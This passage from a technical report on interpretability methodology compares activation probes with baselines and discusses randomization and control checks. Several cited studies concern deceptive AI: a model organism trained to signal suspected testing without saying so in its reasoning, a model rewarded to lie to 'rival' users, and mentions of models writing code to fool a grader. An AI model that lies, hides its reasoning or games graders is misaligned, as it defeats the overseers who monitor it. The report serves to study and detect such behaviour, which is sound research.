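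The researcher also needs an interval, because a gain of 0.03 could be luck. The usual method is a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 statements at random from the test set, allowing repeats, scores both predictors on that sample, and records the difference. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval. Using the same sample for both predictors largely cancels out the effect of an unusually easy draw. If the test set contains several versions of one question, the researcher should draw all the versions together as a group, because they are not independent evidence.

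### A probe that ties with entropy

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used this method to study whether a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details. One of their physics problems is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. Each version also gives the area of the laboratory floor, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer was 64 percent lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

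They built families of four such prompts and used algebra software to confirm that the changing detail could not affect the correct answer. They called a family sensitive if the log probability of the correct answer was at least 0.5 lower on any of the other three prompts than on the first. Of the 135 families in the comparison, 70 were sensitive. The probe was a logistic regression on the layer 18 residual stream at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four prompts.

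| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another language model, asked to judge | 0.480 |
| Words in the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine measurements of the output and the problem, including entropy | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.727 |
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| The nine measurements plus activations | 0.772 |

The probe's lead over entropy is 0.033, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Distinguishing a lead of this size from zero would take about 1,400 families. The estimate may also be too high, because layer 18 was chosen as the best of 28 layers and the interval doesn't account for that choice.

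Adding activations to the nine measurements raised the AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This is closer to a clear result, but the nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 families are too few to fit them all well. The gain over entropy alone is only 0.045. A cleaner test would add the activations to entropy without the other eight measurements.

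The probe's probabilities were slightly more accurate than those from entropy, with a mean squared error of 0.204 against 0.214. But at thresholds that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the stable families, entropy missed fewer of the sensitive ones, 64 percent against the probe's 71 percent.

A near tie is unsurprising here because the label comes from changes in an output probability, and the probe reads the position from which the model then computes its next-token distribution.

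### Why a weak baseline flatters the probe

Mishra and colleagues point out that probing studies often compare a probe only with a random direction or with surface features of the text. Their own probe would have led by 0.11 instead of 0.03 if they had compared it with the words in the prompt.

A random direction is even easier to beat. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5, so any measure with information about the outcome will do better, including an exact copy of the logit difference.

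Poor fitting can also weaken a baseline. Researchers often try a probe at every layer and tune its settings, so a baseline run once with default settings is at a disadvantage. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They trained a probe to predict whether two Qwen3 models had correctly answered hard maths problems. The probe is a small transformer that takes activations from two layers at each step of the model's written reasoning. The baseline uses eleven features of the reasoning text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

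| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

A probe had to beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, a criterion set before the probes were evaluated. The probe would have passed on both models if logistic regression had been the best baseline, since it led by 0.059 and 0.071. But it failed on both because it led gradient-boosted trees, which can capture thresholds and combinations of features, by only 0.035 and 0.036.

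### A small but clear gain

Those two leads are still clearly above zero, with intervals of 0.032 to 0.039 and 0.032 to 0.040 on about 120,000 test answers per model. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by 0.037 for the smaller model (0.034 to 0.040) and by 0.041 for the larger one (0.037 to 0.045). So the probe's score contains some information that the text features lack, though less than its raw AUROC suggests.

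Subhnil and colleagues also used regression to remove the effects of five variables from the probe's score: reasoning length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 on the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 on the larger one. Each drop is a little over a quarter of the original margin above chance.

Those five variables don't include the model's confidence, and the eleven text features don't include any probabilities, so the gain could come from information that the token probabilities also contain. This is a real possibility given how much Carmichael's probes lost once he controlled for confidence. The eleven features also leave out most of what a reader could learn from the reasoning, so a language model that read all of it might be a harder baseline to beat.

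Another of their experiments did include token probabilities in the baselines. For each wrong answer, they restarted the model from various points in its reasoning to see whether it could still reach the correct answer. This divided most of the failures into problems the model couldn't solve even from the start and problems where it lost the solution partway. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart from a single failed attempt, using a transcoder, which re-expresses part of a layer's computation as a very large number of features, few of them active at once. The twelve baselines used the question, the reasoning text, statistics of the model's token probabilities, or combinations of these. The classifier beat the best baseline by 0.049 on the smaller model, just under the required margin, and by 0.055 on the larger, just over it. This is better evidence that activations can add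 to both the text and the output, although the best AUROC was only 0.721.

### Recognising the task instead of the failure

When a test set covers many tasks, a predictor can do well just by recognising the hard ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that solved one programming task on nine of ten attempts and another on one of ten. If every attempt gets its task's failure rate as its score, the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But every attempt at a task gets the same score, so the score can't predict which of those attempts will fail.

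They separate the two abilities with an identity:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task. For the model Laguna-XS.2, which made ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks, w was 0.00068. The pooled AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between runs from different tasks.

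They fitted linear probes to this model's activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The baseline used three numbers: the number of tokens in the run so far, the logarithm of that count, and the number of turns so far. Its pooled AUROC was higher than the best probe's by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029, respectively. Within tasks, however, the baseline scored between 0.502 and 0.503, and the probes averaged 0.513, so neither could do much more than distinguish between tasks. The data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

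The belief score could benefit in the same way if most of the statements on one topic were false. It might then show incremental value over the logit difference just by detecting the topic. To prevent this, the researcher could add the topic to the baseline or compare true and false statements within each topic.

### Asking the model

Another baseline is to ask the model the question the probe is meant to answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did this at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage contained violence, and measured the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". They compared this baseline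 with several kinds of probe, including one on the last token of the same prompt, just before the answer.

The model's own answer was a strong baseline, but with enough labelled examples all the main kinds of probe could beat it, most clearly at detecting wrong answers to factual questions. Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on both the probe's score and the logit difference, and it did about as well as the better of the two. So the activations added almost nothing to the model's answer except where the probe beat it, and there they added roughly the probe's lead.

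Tillman and Mossing put less care into the baseline than into the probes. They spent little effort on the wording of the question and did not let the model reason before answering, so they think they probably underestimated the baseline. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not help, and it tended to make the results worse on harassment and violence. The factual questions also came from SimpleQA, whose creators chose them to be hard for GPT-4o, which may have made the model a particularly poor judge of its own answers. In an informal comparison, they also found that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

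### When a second model describes the activations

Some tools use a language model to translate activations into sentences. The describing model has its own knowledge, which is another possible source of a correct answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such tools, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert activations from a target model into a describing model and ask the describing model a question. For example, if the target has processed the words "United States", the question might be what currency the country uses.

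In the main tests, the target and the describing model were copies of the same model. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the describing model the original text and the question, without any activations. Averaged over six kinds of fact, accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was 64 percent for the baseline, 64 percent for LIT and 38 percent for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it was 68 percent for the baseline, 61 percent for LIT and 27 percent for Patchscopes. Patchscopes scored lowest despite a generous scoring rule. It produces one answer for each layer of the describing model, and was counted as right if any of those answers was correct.

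The tools could succeed by recovering the prompt from the activations and then answering from the describing model's own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the target's activations, and gave an ordinary copy of Llama only the reconstructed text. This copy averaged 64 percent across the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. So we can't tell from these questions whether LIT works this way or reads the target's own knowledge from the activations.

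Li and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the target model and the describing model have different knowledge. If only the target has learned which country a fictional person comes from, a description that reliably names the right country must draw on the target's activations. But the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge instead, and when that model had learned things that the target had not, it produced made-up answers based on its own knowledge. The tools seemed to report what the target had added to the text only when both models had similar knowledge, which is also when the text alone is hardest to beat.

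### An unadapted model as the baseline

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that also had access to the activations. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using methods built on the original Qwen model.

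At the position just before the reasoning begins, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts, and the best score based on the Jacobian lens had 0.717. An activation oracle, a copy of the original model with extra weights trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. With the extra weights switched off, the model scored 0.362 when given the same activation and question.

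An AUROC well below 0.5 still carries information, so the oracle's training may make less difference than it seems to here. Reversing the unadapted model's scores would give a median AUROC of 0.638, slightly higher than the oracle's. Without any reversal, the unadapted model reached 0.580 when Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 18 ways of questioning it. They conclude that the oracle adds little information, if any.

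Because the unadapted model also received the activation, this comparison measures what the oracle's training adds. It can't show whether activations add anything to the text. In one of the four sets, a collection of reasoning tasks called BBH, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the same prompts, the probe with the best median scored 0.850, the lens 0.777 and the oracle 0.716. A text baseline on the other three sets would show whether they contain similar cues.

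### Three tools against a transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) tested whether tools of this kind help someone who already has the transcript. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, such as an odd coding mistake. It then edits the prompt and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Each experiment measures whether a specific claim is true, for example that renaming a function's parameters would prevent the mistake.

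A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, read the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In the other conditions, it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or a sparse autoencoder (which splits them into features, only a few of which are active at once). None of the three tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after manual and automated attempts to get the predictor to use the tools better.

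The predictor sometimes used the tools. In one case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor work out that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the result to what the tools usually reported. Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools almost always reported both, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The tools almost never reported whether the feature caused the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess this from associations spread over thousands of tokens.

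This tests incremental value, since the predictor with a tool also had everything the baseline had. It covers only fairly simple behaviours whose causes anyone can check by rerunning the model. Anthropic also uses such tools to investigate more complex behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and to support claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may do better there, but do not find the result encouraging. They also point out that claims about belief often imply a prediction. If a tool indicates that a model thought it was allowed to get around a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. Most case studies in Anthropic's model reports lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools contributed.

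### What a tie means

A tie means the activations were redundant for predicting this outcome, given these predictors and this baseline. As with the regression controls, it does not show that the internal state is absent. If a model always said what it believed, even a perfect belief score would predict no better than the model's answers.

A tie can also result from a poor probe. In the agent study, the activations encoded the length of the run almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98), yet the best probe, with 2,048 inputs, did worse than a three-input baseline built mainly from that length.

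Subhnil and colleagues found something similar when they tried to locate the step at which a solution was lost. Individual probes came within two steps of it 46.3 percent of the time on average, against 46.9 percent for a rule that used only the length of the reasoning, and none of ten probes beat the rule. But averaging the predictions of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. (With a second way of weighting the training data, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.)

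Their transcoder result also depended on how they represented the activations. When they gave the same classifier the ordinary activations from the same layers, it did worse than the best baseline on both models. The transcoder computes its features from those activations, so it cannot have added information about the failures. It may have made the existing information easier for a simple classifier to use, or the classifier may have benefited just from having 40 to 64 times as many features. They did not test a random expansion of the same size, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

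The belief score and the answer are likely to be almost equally accurate. If they disagree on 50 of the 1,000 statements, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the score is right on 30 of those 50 and the answer is right on the other 20, the difference is one point. A larger random sample would narrow the confidence interval around that difference but would not make the difference bigger.

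## Randomized models and shuffled labels: what these checks catch and miss

A score can beat a baseline and still reflect something the model never learned, such as the wording of the statements. To test for this, researchers repeat the analysis after replacing the model's weights with random numbers, either throughout the model or one layer at a time, or after shuffling the labels used to train the model or a probe. If the result stays the same, it did not depend on learning.

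However, a model's output depends on learning too, so a copy of the output will usually pass.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient, which shows how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector that uses no trained model, and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to its output.

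They then ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. They did this cumulatively, starting from the output layer, until no learned weights remained, and also one layer at a time. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess on new images, so a map that reflects a learned connection between images and labels should look different from the one for a network trained on the correct labels.

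The gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, so they can't help anyone debug a model.

Integrated gradients averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the result by the image. Randomizing the model's top layers scrambled the signs in the importance map, and the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The multiplication explains this, because a black pixel has a value of zero and so gets zero importance from any model. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how the researcher compares the maps.

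Whether a method passes the randomized-model check can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed because its maps differed visibly between trained and random models. If an image contains only one object, almost any method will highlight it, whatever the model has learned.

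### Control tasks for probes

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn a task that the model did not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes an arbitrary task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. No model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the tag. They then calculated

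selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their percentages for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

We can learn little about ELMo from the larger neural network's 0.1-point lead on the real task, because that network could memorise almost anything. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored higher on the arbitrary version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

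Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. Later work with conditional probing explained the apparent loss from the first layer to the second in a similar way.

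*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations already contain. The study's prompt-based probe got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what is easy to read from the activations as well as the power of the probe.

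A control task for the belief score would need labels that a probe could memorise. If the researcher gave every statement its own random label, even a very powerful probe would score only about 50 percent on new statements. The researcher could instead assign "true" or "false" at random to each city, give every statement about that city the same label, and test on new statements about the same cities. A high score would then show that the probe can succeed by recognising cities.

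### Controls for position

The best control depends on what the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), the probe could have exploited position. Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the patched run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.

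Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from an activation's position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to measure this. They trained the first to predict a random label shared by all activations at the same position, which it could do only by detecting position. They trained the second on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed the link between label and question. The table gives average AUROCs over 25 tasks.

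| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the activations do reveal position to some extent. The second is more informative, because it shows how well a probe could predict recovery from position alone. The answer is barely better than chance, so position explains little of the real probe's success. (On one task, causal judgement, Qwen's real probe was itself close to chance, at 0.524.)

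Neither control tests whether the probe is only detecting the model's upcoming output. The activations come from late layers, and at any given position the correct answer may be about to appear in some chains but not in others. A probe that detected the upcoming token, as Han and colleagues' probes did, could predict recovery without detecting anything more about the reasoning. Shuffling labels within positions would break the link between that token and recovery, along with every other link to the labels, so the gap between the real and control probes can't rule out this explanation.

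### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, is a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of numbers called latents, almost all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each latent and rebuilds the activation from the few that are active:

activation ≈ sum of (latent's value × latent's direction)

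Training makes the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible while keeping most latents at zero. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept the model uses.

Researchers often judge this with an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "terms related to economic development". A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

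Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix;
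- the same, but with the original token embeddings and unembedding matrix left in place.

They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's vector with a new random one every time the token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on most measures of reconstruction. The gap in interpretability between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the score separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

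A random transformer can produce interpretable latents because it still carries information about each token from layer to layer. One latent in a fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The activations of such a latent are easy to predict, but they reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, while in random models the latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They allow that sparse autoencoders may learn more from a trained model, but claim that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of this.

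### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

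They report that the baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72). The last two baseline figures come from different baselines, though, as their detailed results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B show:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept from one latent | Editing facts |
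|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder throughout, so "match" is too strong a word. In 30 comparisons across two language models, the trained version was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at predicting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20, even though each comparison used only three training runs. But guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test, and a largely random autoencoder achieves most of the trained one's improvement over that. Reporting the trained score of 0.72 without a baseline would therefore greatly overstate what training achieved.

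The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 percent of its squared length in new directions, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers that share to about 10 percent, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the concept score from 0.659 to 0.637. Both scores were still well above chance, which supports their argument better than the headline comparison does.

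A separate test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mostly the ones that were active most often, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. So good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true directions, even when we know they exist.

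### Aligning random networks with an algorithm

Some researchers go beyond reading activations and try to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Consider the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One simple algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose the answer. To test whether a model works this way, the researcher does the following:

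1. Run the model on two prompts and save an activation from each.
2. Transform both activations with a learned function, called an alignment map, which is supposed to isolate the name-order variable in certain coordinates.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second activation into the first, reverse the transformation and let the model finish.
4. Check whether its answer is the one the algorithm would give if its name-order variable were changed in the same way.

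The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, and they usually restrict the map to linear functions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, there is always a map that aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves. The two most important assumptions are that each activation preserves the entire input and that every possible answer has an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then do the computation itself, by identifying the input, working out what answer the algorithm would give, and supplying an activation that the network just converts into the corresponding word.

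The proof assumes that the network can solve the task, but in the experiments a flexible map also reached 100 percent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't solve it. In a model with 410 million parameters that only began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the most flexible map tested gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

Unlike the flexible maps, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance on the task. The flexible maps also did badly when the test prompts used names absent from training. Testing on a randomized model or on new names can therefore reveal when the map, rather than the model, is performing the task.

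Restricting maps to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output. They imagine a model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

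Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", the value along the verb direction is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" whenever the verb value is positive. "The man next to the counter" then has the coordinates (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −0.5). If the map uses the diagonal between the two axes and copies the woman's position along it into the man's activation, the result is (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", which makes it look as though it uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, although it never does. Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps that found such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

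### Why a copy of the output passes

Suppose the belief score is exactly the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", and it separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. If the researcher randomizes the whole model, those logits will be unrelated to the facts, and the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. The drop shows that the score depends on what the model has learned, but the model's output depends on that too. A score that detected a real belief would fall in the same way, so this check can't distinguish it from one that re-measures the output.

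The same copy would do very well on the control task with random labels for cities. The logit difference contains no information about those labels, so the copy's control accuracy would be about 50 percent, and its selectivity would be as high as its real accuracy allows. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true here, but the representation could encode the property only because it encodes the answer the model is about to give. Shuffling a probe's training labels has the same weakness, as Carmichael's confidence-controlled probes showed earlier.

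When a score survives randomization, the usual causes are the input, the architecture or a flexible readout, none of which is output leakage. Guided backpropagation recovered the edges in the image, the random Pythia models passed on token identities, and the flexible alignment maps did the task themselves. The belief score could also survive if most of the false statements in the test contained the word "not", because a random transformer would still carry information about that word through its layers.

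A copy of the logit difference would fail the check, however, if the researcher judges the score by how often it agrees with the model's own answers. The copy agrees every time, in a random model as well as a trained one. But failing wouldn't prove that the score is a copy, because a probe on the middle layer could also predict a random model's answers quite well, just because the residual stream carries that layer's activation to the end of the model.

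The position control suggests a way to use label shuffling to test whether a probe re-measures the output. This idea and the one in the next subsection are the report's own reasoning, not established methods. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict whether statements are true. The researcher could group statements with nearly equal logit differences and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often statements with a given logit difference are true, so how much the original probe outperforms it would measure what the activations add to the logit difference.

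The belief score's labels are the model's own answers, so every statement with a positive logit difference is labeled "true" and every statement with a negative one is labeled "false". This shuffle only swaps labels within each group, so it would change nothing. The control would equal the real score, and selectivity would be zero.

### Randomizing only the layers above

Another variant tests directly whether a score depends on the model's output by randomizing only the part of the model between the measured activation and that output.

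1. Run the original procedure and save the score for each statement.
2. Randomize every layer above the measured one, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. (Heap and colleagues' method of matching the original mean and variance would keep the weights at a realistic scale.)
3. Give the altered model the same prompts and repeat the whole procedure, including collecting answers, choosing statements, assigning labels and finding the direction. Use the same random seeds as before.
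4. Compare the old and new scores for each statement.

Randomizing the layers above the measured layer does not change the activations at that layer, because information in a transformer flows upward. If the procedure uses only those activations and labels from outside the model, every score will also stay the same. If any score changes, the formula, the labels or some other step depends on the layers above.

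For example, suppose four training statements have the activations (4, 1), (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0). The original model answers "true" to the first two and "false" to the others. The averages of the two groups are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so the belief direction is (2, 1), as before. A new statement with the activation (2, 2) scores 6, which is above the halfway point of 4.5, so the researcher reads it as belief.

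Now suppose that, with random upper layers, the model answers "true" to the first and third statements. The averages become (3, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), the direction becomes (2, 0), and the new statement scores 4, which is the new halfway point. The apparent belief has disappeared, even though the model processes the statement the same way up to the measured layer. If the researcher had labeled the statements by whether they were actually true, the direction would still be (2, 1) and the score would still be 6.

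The belief score's definition already shows that its labels come from the output, so the test only confirms this. The test would be more useful for a long analysis pipeline, where links to the output are harder to see. For instance, a researcher might keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, or choose the layer where the score best matches the answers. Either step could change the score even if the labels and the formula looked independent of the output.

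A change means something different here than in the saliency tests. Adebayo and colleagues also began by randomizing the top layers, but they counted a change in the map as a success because a saliency map is supposed to explain the output. The gradient passed their test partly because its formula contains the output. If a score is supposed to reveal something other than the output, the same sensitivity is a warning that it may be re-measuring the output.

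A change is only a warning, because a measure can depend on the upper layers for good reasons. Mehrafarin and Konstas's labels, for example, would change because they are meant to record an activation's effect on the answer. The size of the change is also hard to interpret, since it depends partly on which answers the random layers happen to produce. A model with random upper layers may answer "true" to everything. There is then no "false" average and the procedure can't continue, though this still shows that the procedure needs the model's answers.

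The test also requires fixed text. If the model writes its own reasoning, randomizing the upper layers will turn that reasoning into nonsense, and the activations at later positions will change because the words have changed. The researcher would have to feed the original reasoning into the altered model instead.

Randomizing the upper layers would not detect leakage through correlation. Marks and Tegmark labelled their plain statements about cities by whether they were true, so a direction built from those statements would be unchanged by the randomization, even if it tracked the probability of the wording instead of truth.

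## Experiments that separate the internal state from the output

A copy of the model's output passes most randomization checks, so to distinguish it from a belief, researchers need cases where the internal state and the answer differ. They can choose a task where the property they want to measure differs from the model's answer, or change an activation and see what happens to the score and the answer.

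### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Researchers who want to detect lying often train a probe on examples where the model is honest, then apply it where the model may be lying. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed why the result is hard to interpret, using a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version it answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to the two values on every trial. If the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the labels are:

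| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. It is therefore impossible to tell from these trials which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

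On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so any score's AUROC for the truth is 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.02 for the truth has one of 0.98 for the prescribed answer. Such a probe may just be tracking the answer, but a researcher who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

The remedy is to train the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. Jayabahu tried this on Gemma-2-9B, after rewarding the model for lying to rivals until it lied on every rival test trial. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in all three runs, on the same activations. These probes can't have been copying the model's answer, because that answer was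 always false on rival trials and copying it would have given an AUROC of 0.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples and had seen labelled lies. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have labelled lies to train on.

Training a probe only on ally trials doesn't always produce an answer probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same bit every time, regardless of the truth, and their ally-trained probes still ranked the truth fairly well on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In several of the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the last layer, it had reached 1.000 at an earlier layer, so the failure came in the later layers, closer to the output.

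### Two probes that pass the same validation

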